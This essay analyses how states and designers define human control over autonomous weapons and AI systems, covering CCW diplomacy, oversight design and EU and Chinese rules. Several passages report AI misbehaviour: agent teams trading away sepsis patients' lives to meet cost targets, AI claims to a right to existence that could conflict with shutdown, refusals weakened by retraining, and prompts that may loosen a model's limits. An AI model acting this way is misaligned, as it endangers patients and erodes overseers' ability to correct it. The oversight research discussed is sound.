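Armies are already deciding in practice how much human control to keep, while diplomats still argue about it. Bode and colleagues argue that these decisions shape the standard for human control without anyone announcing it. Engineers decide what a system treats as a target and what its operator sees. Armies then train operators for the role this design gives them, and after years of use that role seems normal. Diplomats can eventually cite it as an example of appropriate control.

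Bode and colleagues draw their main evidence from air defence. Operators may choose from a list of targets that the system proposes, or have only a short time to veto an attack. Their role has become smaller but more complicated. The researchers think meaningful control requires an operator to understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the result. They find that air defence operators do not meet these conditions, and conclude that reduced human control is becoming an accepted norm.

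The United States has cited the Phalanx and Aegis air defence systems as models of how people and machines should work together. In September 2026 Singapore also used the speed of air defence to argue against requiring that people be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation.

Singapore's point is reasonable for incoming missiles, but a military can accept limited human control over a ship's guns at sea and still demand much more over a drone above a town. The danger is that negotiators will write a general rule loose enough to cover hard cases such as missile defence. Similar weapons may also help explain why states with different traditions end up with similar positions, since militaries that use them give their operators similar jobs.

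### "Control and human judgment"

The CCW's expert group spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument. It adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026. The text isn't binding, but the arguments over successive versions of its wording on human control are a good test of both the cultural and the interest-based explanations.

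Many delegations first asked for "meaningful human control". ICT4Peace's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) recorded growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A year later the draft read "human judgment and control", and in the final week the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead.

The word order matters because "human" modifies both nouns in the earlier phrase but may modify only "judgment" in the later one. An automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the debate. Pakistan objected that the new order could suggest a machine controlling itself. Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old phrase implied continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Britain also supported it, arguing that a weapon may need controls besides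 human mechanisms.

The split between states does not follow cultural or military traditions. Australia, Britain, Israel and Japan supported the new order. Belgium, Bulgaria, China, Norway, Pakistan and Sri Lanka preferred the old one, though some were willing to compromise. Britain and Norway took different sides although both belong to NATO, as did Japan and China, which share much of their classical philosophy. China argued that control is the core idea and already includes judgment, which doesn't sound especially Confucian or Marxist.

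Interest shows more clearly in the debate on practical measures. The draft listed limits on the types of targets and on the scale, duration and area of an operation. It also required that a human authorise substantial changes to the mission and that people be able to deactivate the weapon.

China wanted to keep only the limit on types of targets, and to include deactivation "as needed". This is a weak demand, given that China's own definition treats the impossibility of termination as a defining danger. The United States found the rule on changes to the mission impractical and wanted deactivation to depend on what was feasible. But it also asked for stronger wording elsewhere, arguing that people must actually limit harm to civilians, not merely be able to.

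The adopted report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. People may exercise this control directly or indirectly. The report no longer includes the rule that a human must authorise changes to the mission. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version also omits earlier references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. An article from the Lieber Institute concludes that the report does little more than restate existing law.

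That judgment is slightly harsh, because states also agreed for the first time on a working description of an autonomous weapon. The chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers a weapon that chooses its own targets from within a category, such as the drone in the test case. China joined the consensus, although this description is much wider than its own 2018 definition. Accepting a working description in a non-binding report commits a government to little, so China's agreement doesn't show that it would accept the description in a treaty.

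### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument. The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. More than 95 countries supported a treaty during the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots, as quoted by Anews.

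The conference gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference president, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The Associated Press gives the agreed verb as "elaborate". The United States had asked for five years, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of a German news report.

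Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates looked for a compromise. Accounts of other countries' positions conflict. The Romanian summary lists Germany among the opponents of a binding law, but the German foreign ministry said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol and might also accept another mandate.

The result mostly reflects the voting rule. The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block what nearly all the others want. The General Assembly decides by majority, and supporting a resolution there commits a state to very little. The 163 votes came from countries with very different traditions, which suggests tradition does not prevent agreement on the general aim, but the vote does not show how many of those states would sign a strict treaty.

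Campaigners could take the issue to the General Assembly or to a separate treaty conference, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did before 2008. Bode and colleagues doubt that Russia would join a process in which it had no veto.

### Human decisions on nuclear weapons

The clearest agreement between rival powers is the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An elected president and the head of a Leninist party accepted the same wording, although their systems give authority over that decision to different people and justify it differently.

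Interest easily explains this agreement. Both leaders want to keep the decision for themselves, both would suffer from an accidental launch, and neither had to give up a known weapon. The statement includes no inspections and doesn't specify how far software may shape the warnings and options a leader sees. The agreement shows that states with different traditions can support the same minimum when they share a danger and give up little. States would give up more by limiting drones, because their armies already rely on them.

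### Culture as an excuse

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong warned in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) that governments and others could use culture to escape ethical demands on AI. They might claim that their culture lacks a value such as privacy, or that a competing value, such as state intervention, should take priority. Wong was writing about human rights and AI governance in general, but a government could also defend a weak rule on autonomous weapons by describing it as its own tradition of control and calling criticism disrespectful.

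At the CCW, governments appeal to sovereignty more often than to culture. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. China told the experts that countries understand "responsible" differently, that legal obligations are internal affairs, and that a uniform standard is therefore impossible. These arguments can have the same effect as a cultural excuse, because they let a state accept a principle and decide for itself whether it has complied.

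But not every claim of difference is an excuse, since shared wording can hide real disagreement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes an American objection that states do not interpret "human control" and related terms in the same way. The objection served American interests, but it was also correct. Turkey and Norway both joined the consensus on the September report. Before it was adopted, Turkey recorded its view that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard, while Norway had argued that people must be able to apply their judgment to the weapon and reassess an attack as circumstances change.

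One way to tell an excuse from a sincere difference is to ask whether a government would accept the same argument from its enemy. If Russia says that each state may choose its own methods of control, it should accept Ukraine deciding alone how closely to supervise drones over Russian towns. Another is to ask whether the government follows the principle at home when doing so goes against its interests. Neither test requires judging whether a tradition is authentic.

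### How far each explanation gets

Interest explains most of the opposition to binding rules, including the agreement between Russia and the United States, Turkey's reservations, and much of China's narrow definition. It explains support for the rules less well. Many supporters have few such weapons to lose, but Norway and Ukraine are exceptions.

Tradition explains some of the vocabulary states use. Russian officials can draw on the distinction between *kontrol* and *upravlenie*, the American preference for "judgment" suits mission command, and the Holy See speaks of conscience. These word choices can matter when lawyers interpret a treaty, but they have not predicted which governments want one.

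The two explanations also overlap, because governments need ideas to work out what their interests are. Bode and colleagues connect Russia's stance partly to its leaders' belief that Russia is a great power. That belief can make a veto seem essential even when a treaty would do Russia little military harm. The belief comes more from political history than from any philosophy of command.

The talks of 2027 and 2028 may be a better test, especially if some governments' interests change before they have to choose. Pakistan has called for a ban while facing a richer rival in India. If it begins to export autonomous drones and still wants binding rules, narrow interest will have failed to predict its position.

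## What the different concepts imply for the design of AI oversight

The diplomats in Geneva agreed on "control and human judgment" without settling who should judge, or how. Engineers and managers can't leave that open, because before a system runs, somebody has to write its instructions, decide who can start it and what makes it stop, and record who answers for the results. Five questions cover most of these choices, and the answers differ among the six concepts. The answers in the table are inferences, since most of the traditions are older than software and none is uniform.

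| | Command by intent | Feedback loop | Party authority | Role and remonstrance | Entrusted duty | Community control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may authorise? | The commander | One commander | The Party committee; the commander in emergencies | The holder of the superior role | A person fit to judge | The operator and the affected community |
| How do people express instructions? | Purpose and limits | Orders, corrected after reports | Plans within Party policy | Duties of a role | A specific mandate | Terms of consent |
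| When should the system object or stop? | When an order defeats its purpose | When reports or orders stop getting through | When a case becomes politically sensitive | Before carrying out a wrong order | When nobody accountable can judge | When someone breaks the terms or the community withdraws consent |
| Who is answerable? | The commander | The commander, personally | The commander, to the Party | The superior, and a subordinate who kept quiet | Whoever delegated the power | Named individuals and the group that benefits |
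| Who else must be heard? | Subordinates | Units that report | The political officer | Honest advisers | People who can give counsel | People who live with the system |

The answers about instructions are fairly compatible, because one document can state a purpose, limits, a role and the terms a community accepted. In each of the other four rows, some answers conflict.

### Where the answers conflict

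A commander and a community cannot both have the final say. If a hospital director approves a system for ranking patients and the patients' council rejects it, the designers have to make one of those decisions binding. Confucian remonstrance offers a middle position, in which a minister has a right to be heard but no veto. A community veto makes more sense when a system serves or watches only that community, such as cameras in a housing block. When a system helps one group and harms another, neither group should have a veto, and a legislature or court is better placed to decide.

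The concepts differ most on whether a machine should stop when communications fail. The feedback-loop view would halt it, while mission command would let it carry on. Neither rule suits every system, so it helps to ask which mistake people could undo afterwards. A payroll agent that loses contact with its supervisor should probably keep paying wages, because an overpaid employee can return the money. An agent that is cancelling contracts should wait, because a supplier that loses its contract may go out of business before the mistake is corrected.

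Answerability divides the concepts too. Soviet one-man command puts responsibility on a single officer, while committees and communities tend to share it.

### One agent in charge of safety, or all of them

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, provide unusually direct evidence on named and shared responsibility, although they studied AI agents and not people. They asked single agents and teams of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27, which made the lowest possible average cost

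(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents had to choose between lives and money, and teams gave up more lives than single agents did. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 and 5 points with two less capable models.

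Srinivasan and colleagues then changed who was responsible for safety. In one version, the manager named one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file. In another, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and was told to fix any problem, whoever had caused it. In a third, coders had to report their concerns to the manager. Naming a lead worked best, though results varied across models, and the other two versions did not bring the teams back to the level of a single agent. Only combining a named lead with a written safety specification did so reliably.

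According to the agents' logs, teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix what they noticed. These differences may explain most of the single agents' advantage, which shrank from an estimated 24 points to 4 after Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for them.

This resembles a 1968 finding by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané that people were slower to help in an emergency when they believed others had also heard it. But the new evidence is limited. All the models came from Anthropic's Claude family, and the same behaviours explained much less of the gap on a second task, a news recommender. The model that read the logs also had information about how each run ended, which may have influenced its judgments even though it had to quote evidence for them. And victims cannot sue an AI safety lead, so it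 is responsible only in the sense that it has a job to do.

The comparison is still useful to designers, because coders could fix anything whether one of them was the lead or all were responsible. The main difference was whether a particular person had the job. A committee can reasonably authorise a system, but it should also name one member who tests the whole system and can halt it.

### Refusing unlawful orders

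International law expects soldiers to refuse some orders. A soldier who obeys an order to commit a war crime is still guilty if he or she knew the act was unlawful, or should have known because the act, like shooting prisoners, was manifestly unlawful. Engineers could build a similar refusal into machines. In the 2000s the American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that checks a proposed attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any attack that would violate them.

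The standard of manifest unlawfulness suits software fairly well. A weapon can check its target against a list of hospitals much more reliably than it can assess whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. It could therefore block attacks on anything on the list and refer doubtful cases to a person.

Deciding who should control the refusal is harder. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. To have the building stormed, the plotters would have had to persuade or replace many people. A drone fleet's refusal to fire on crowds may depend on a single file, which anyone with the authority to issue a software update could delete overnight. Anyone who has a copy of an AI model can also weaken its refusals with a little further training.

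A ruler could also abuse the mechanism without removing it. If the government writes the list of unlawful orders, it can add any order from an officer it distrusts, and the army's weapons might then reject orders from a lawful successor. A manufacturer could use the list to enforce its own foreign policy. An enemy without access to the software might still stop a weapon from firing by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck, though doing so violates the law of war.

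Designers can make tampering harder by requiring two people from separate organisations to approve any change to the list, and by storing a record of changes where the unit that uses the weapon cannot alter it. These measures will not stop a government that controls both organisations, but they may leave evidence for a later court.

Whatever the list contains, a machine should never be able to refuse an authorised order to stop.

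### The EU's rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including AI for hiring, border control and decisions about public benefits. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover armed drones.

Under Article 14, companies that develop high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The developer can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that will use it. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

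- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated results;
- interpret the results correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An additional rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Authorities are especially likely to use the technology in those areas, so the exception could be large.

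It is important that the two reviewers check each match separately. If each misses 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first, 10% will still get through, and the second signature will only make the review look more careful.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including biometric identification and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

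Xie and Cullen (2025) object in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* that major laws and guidelines, including the AI Act, call for effective oversight but do not define it as a capacity that people can develop. The Act does require organisations to assign oversight to people with suitable competence and training, but it does not specify how to test for these.

*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) suggests a form of training based on how early monastic communities made decisions. Participants study an AI application on their own, and each writes down the most serious risk and one recommendation. They then read these aloud in turn while the others take notes without commenting. Finally, each person reads out someone else's recommendation that they found especially relevant. This should make it harder for a senior colleague to dominate the discussion.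 Crafa and Scantamburlo tried the exercise in 2024 with a company, a group of researchers and a class of students, mainly to explore whether it was practical, which is a separate question from whether it helps overseers catch more errors.

### China's civilian rules

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control and to build technology that people can review, monitor and trace. It also emphasises national sovereignty and a greater voice for developing countries. It is therefore concerned mostly with giving states a say, and less with giving one to the people who use a system or live with its decisions.

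The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, nonbinding guidance that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, is more practical. It treats preventing loss of control as a principle, and recommends that people keep the final decision at critical points and have a way to cut a system off in an extreme situation. Chinese officials also often describe good AI as "controllable" (*kekong*). In technology policy, that word can mean independence from foreign suppliers, which doesn't require anyone to supervise what the technology does.

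Binding rules make the political limits clearer. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", so the humans in control may not choose the system's purposes freely. But under the Personal Information Protection Law, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse one that a machine made alone. EU data protection law contains a similar right. The two legal systems probably differ more in how easily someone can enforce these provisions against the government than in how the provisions are worded.

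### Co-alignment

Some researchers want to change what a machine values instead of relying on people to supervise it. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes two layers of protection against future AI that is too intelligent for people to check reliably. In the outer layer, automated tools would look for differences between the system's values and human ones, and people would keep the final decision. In the inner layer, engineers would give the system a sense of self, an ability to infer what others think and feel, and empathy, so that it would avoid harm without being told to. People and AI would then shape their values together, and people would have to change some of theirs.

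The two layers work together only as long as people and AI agree. If the system argues that a human value is out of date and people can reject the argument, co-alignment is a form of consultation, in which the AI resembles a Confucian minister. If people cannot reject it, their safety depends on the system's goodwill. Zeng and colleagues also expect superintelligent systems to ask for rights such as privacy and existence, which could be hard to reconcile with a stop button.

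Chinese philosophy plays only a small part in the proposal. Zeng and colleagues use a teaching of Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Confucian philosopher, to argue that AI contains neither good nor evil before training and acquires both from human data. But Wang thought people are born with the ability to tell right from wrong, which Zeng and colleagues say current AI lacks. Their account of how a machine might become moral draws more on the way mammals care for their young. They report no experiment of their own but cite two earlier studies in which agents with simulated empathy put others first when interests conflicted.

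### Did Buddhism make the chatbot safer?

In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) tested their proposal, which draws on four Buddhist principles: mindfulness (watching one's own reasoning), emptiness (treating beliefs and goals as provisional), non-duality (not drawing a sharp line between oneself and others) and boundless care. They attached different instructions to 100 potentially harmful requests, gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and had the same model score the answers from 0 to 100.

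| Added instruction | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| "Prior relaxation" | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

In the experiment, "prior relaxation" comes closest to a plain instruction to reflect. The model first lists its possible biases, the harm that different answers could do, the ethical considerations and the limits of its knowledge, then answers the request taking that list into account. Apart from a reminder that beliefs are provisional, the instruction contains little that is Buddhist, yet it produced 9.4 points of the 15.3-point gain, or about 62%.

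The other 5.9 points could come from Buddhism, but the evidence is weak. Laukkonen and colleagues used Tukey's test, which adjusts for the number of comparisons. Based on their published averages and spreads, two instructions would need to differ by about 6.4 points to count as significantly different. A test that accounted for every instruction facing the same 100 requests might detect a smaller difference. The scoring also favours the contemplative prompts, since 40% of the score rewards wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance. A polite refusal to help someone cheat in an exam is safe but would lose points for lacking depth.

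*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) followed this up with newer models and measured refusals separately. The contemplative prompt produced many more safe answers to harmful requests and only slightly more refusals of harmless ones. Telling a model that it was an accountant who helps clients evade taxes also produced more safe answers, but largely because the model refused more requests of every kind. The result for the contemplative prompt is more convincing than the first study's because it is harder to attribute to the scoring. But the comparison prompts gave the model a role, such as philosopher or accountant, so they do not show whether the effect came from Buddhist ideas or from a general instruction to reflect. In another part of the study, having two copies of the same model hold a long conversation before the safety test also tended to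 make answers safer. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, even a conversation about arithmetic helped.

Reflection probably caused most of the effect in the first experiment, and nobody has yet shown that the tradition added much. A fair test would compare the contemplative prompt with a secular one of the same length and use judges who don't reward answers for sounding wise.

The principle of emptiness also raises a problem for oversight. One of the instructions is for the model to treat its rules as "contextually sensitive guidelines rather than fixed imperatives", so it may not treat a supervisor's absolute limit as absolute. Laukkonen and colleagues could reply that a system less attached to its goals has less reason to resist correction. Both effects are plausible, and researchers could measure them by giving a model a firm limit and a persuasive reason to break it, with and without the instruction.

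### An AI agent that handles benefit claims

Suppose a city uses an AI agent to check claims for public benefits. A hotel worker earns €12,000 between April and September and nothing from October to March, when she claims €600 a month. Nobody may claim for a month in which they earned more than €800. The finance department tells the agent to spread each person's yearly income evenly:

12,000 / 12 = €1,000 a month

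On this calculation she earned too much in all six months and must repay 6 × 600 = €3,600, although she actually owes nothing. Australia's Robodebt scheme made this kind of error between 2015 and 2019, when it averaged yearly income and demanded money from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would be unlawful.

The city could model the agent's design on mission command. A named director sets limits and states the purpose, which is to pay eligible people the right amount and recover overpayments. The agent handles cases on its own within those limits. It may notice that the worker's payslips contradict the averages and object that the new instruction defeats the purpose. But the director can overrule it in a minute, and 2,000 debt notices go out that afternoon. It is clear who is answerable, but the claimants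 get no say until the notices arrive.

A design based on community control would require a panel of claimants and caseworkers to approve every change in how the agent calculates income or recovers money. Someone on the panel has probably done seasonal work and would spot the mistake. But the panel meets once a month, so if a software fault leaves thousands of people short of rent money, they must wait until the next meeting for a fix. The panel might also block a recovery that the law requires. If it approves a bad rule, no member is clearly to blame.

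The city can't give both the director and the panel the final say, but it can treat decisions differently according to the harm they might do. The director could immediately order any change that continues or increases payments. A change that cuts or reclaims payments would wait for the panel's opinion. The director would then decide, publish the reasons and answer for the result. The city would recover money somewhat more slowly, and the panel would lose its veto.

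The software can enforce part of this arrangement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates an agent's authority into what data it may read, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what actions it may take. The city could allow its agent to read tax records, infer a possible overpayment and draft a letter, but not to send a debt notice or stop a payment.

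A caseworker would then have to approve each notice, which works only if there are few enough to review properly. A caseworker with 400 notices in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, hardly enough time to open the payslips. The agent should therefore slow down when its supervisors fall behind.

Pressing the stop button might stop the payments as well as the agent, so the city would have to define a safe state in which existing payments continue and recoveries pause. Article 14 requires a safe state for systems like this one but does not define it, and an engineer who had never relied on benefits might easily choose the wrong one.

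### Local variation and a common minimum

What people do with a system can also shape what they mean by control. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared 698 threads from two new communities on Reddit, an American discussion site, in early 2026. Members of r/openclaw run AI agents on their own computers, while r/moltbook is about a social network for AI agents. Both communities were concerned about human control, but in r/openclaw it meant permissions, spending limits and ways to undo an agent's actions. In r/moltbook, according to Shi and DiFranzo, it was more about whether an agent's posts were legitimate and who was responsible for them.

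The study covers about a week of discussion, and a single analyst assigned the themes. In the main comparison, 79% of r/moltbook threads fell under "reliability/execution risk", which fits poorly with the conclusion that its members cared mostly about legitimacy. The words that distinguished the topics also included the names of the two products, so the statistics probably exaggerate the difference. Still, someone who runs an agent and someone who reads its posts may plausibly want different things from control. If so, oversight rules need to vary with a person's role at least as much as with their country.

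A common minimum should therefore consist of specific requirements. A reasonable version would include:

- a named person who can halt the system, with enough time and information to know when to do so;
- a safe state, chosen in advance, that also works when communications fail;
- a record of orders and overrides that the operator cannot alter alone;
- an explanation and a human review for people whom a decision harms.

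Much else in the design can vary. Organisations can choose whether a committee or a single manager authorises a system. The system can object bluntly or tactfully, and people who want more connection with AI can have a friendlier interface and still keep the stop button.

This minimum fits some traditions better than others. Requiring a named person is closer to one-man command than to collective leadership, and a right to review gives individuals a claim against the group. But the case for naming someone doesn't depend on preferring either tradition, since shared responsibility also failed in teams of AI agents. A Party committee could comply by naming one of its members. Chinese law already lets people refuse some automated decisions, so individual review is not only a Western demand. War is the hardest case, because people under attack cannot ask for a review beforehand. For them, the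 right to review can mean only an investigation and compensation afterwards.

Communities should be free to add to the minimum standard of oversight, for example by requiring residents' consent before the police fly a drone over their street. They should not lower that standard on the grounds that their staff respect authority. If junior employees are reluctant to overrule a system that their director chose, the organisation should run drills in which the system makes an obvious mistake and check whether anyone stops it.
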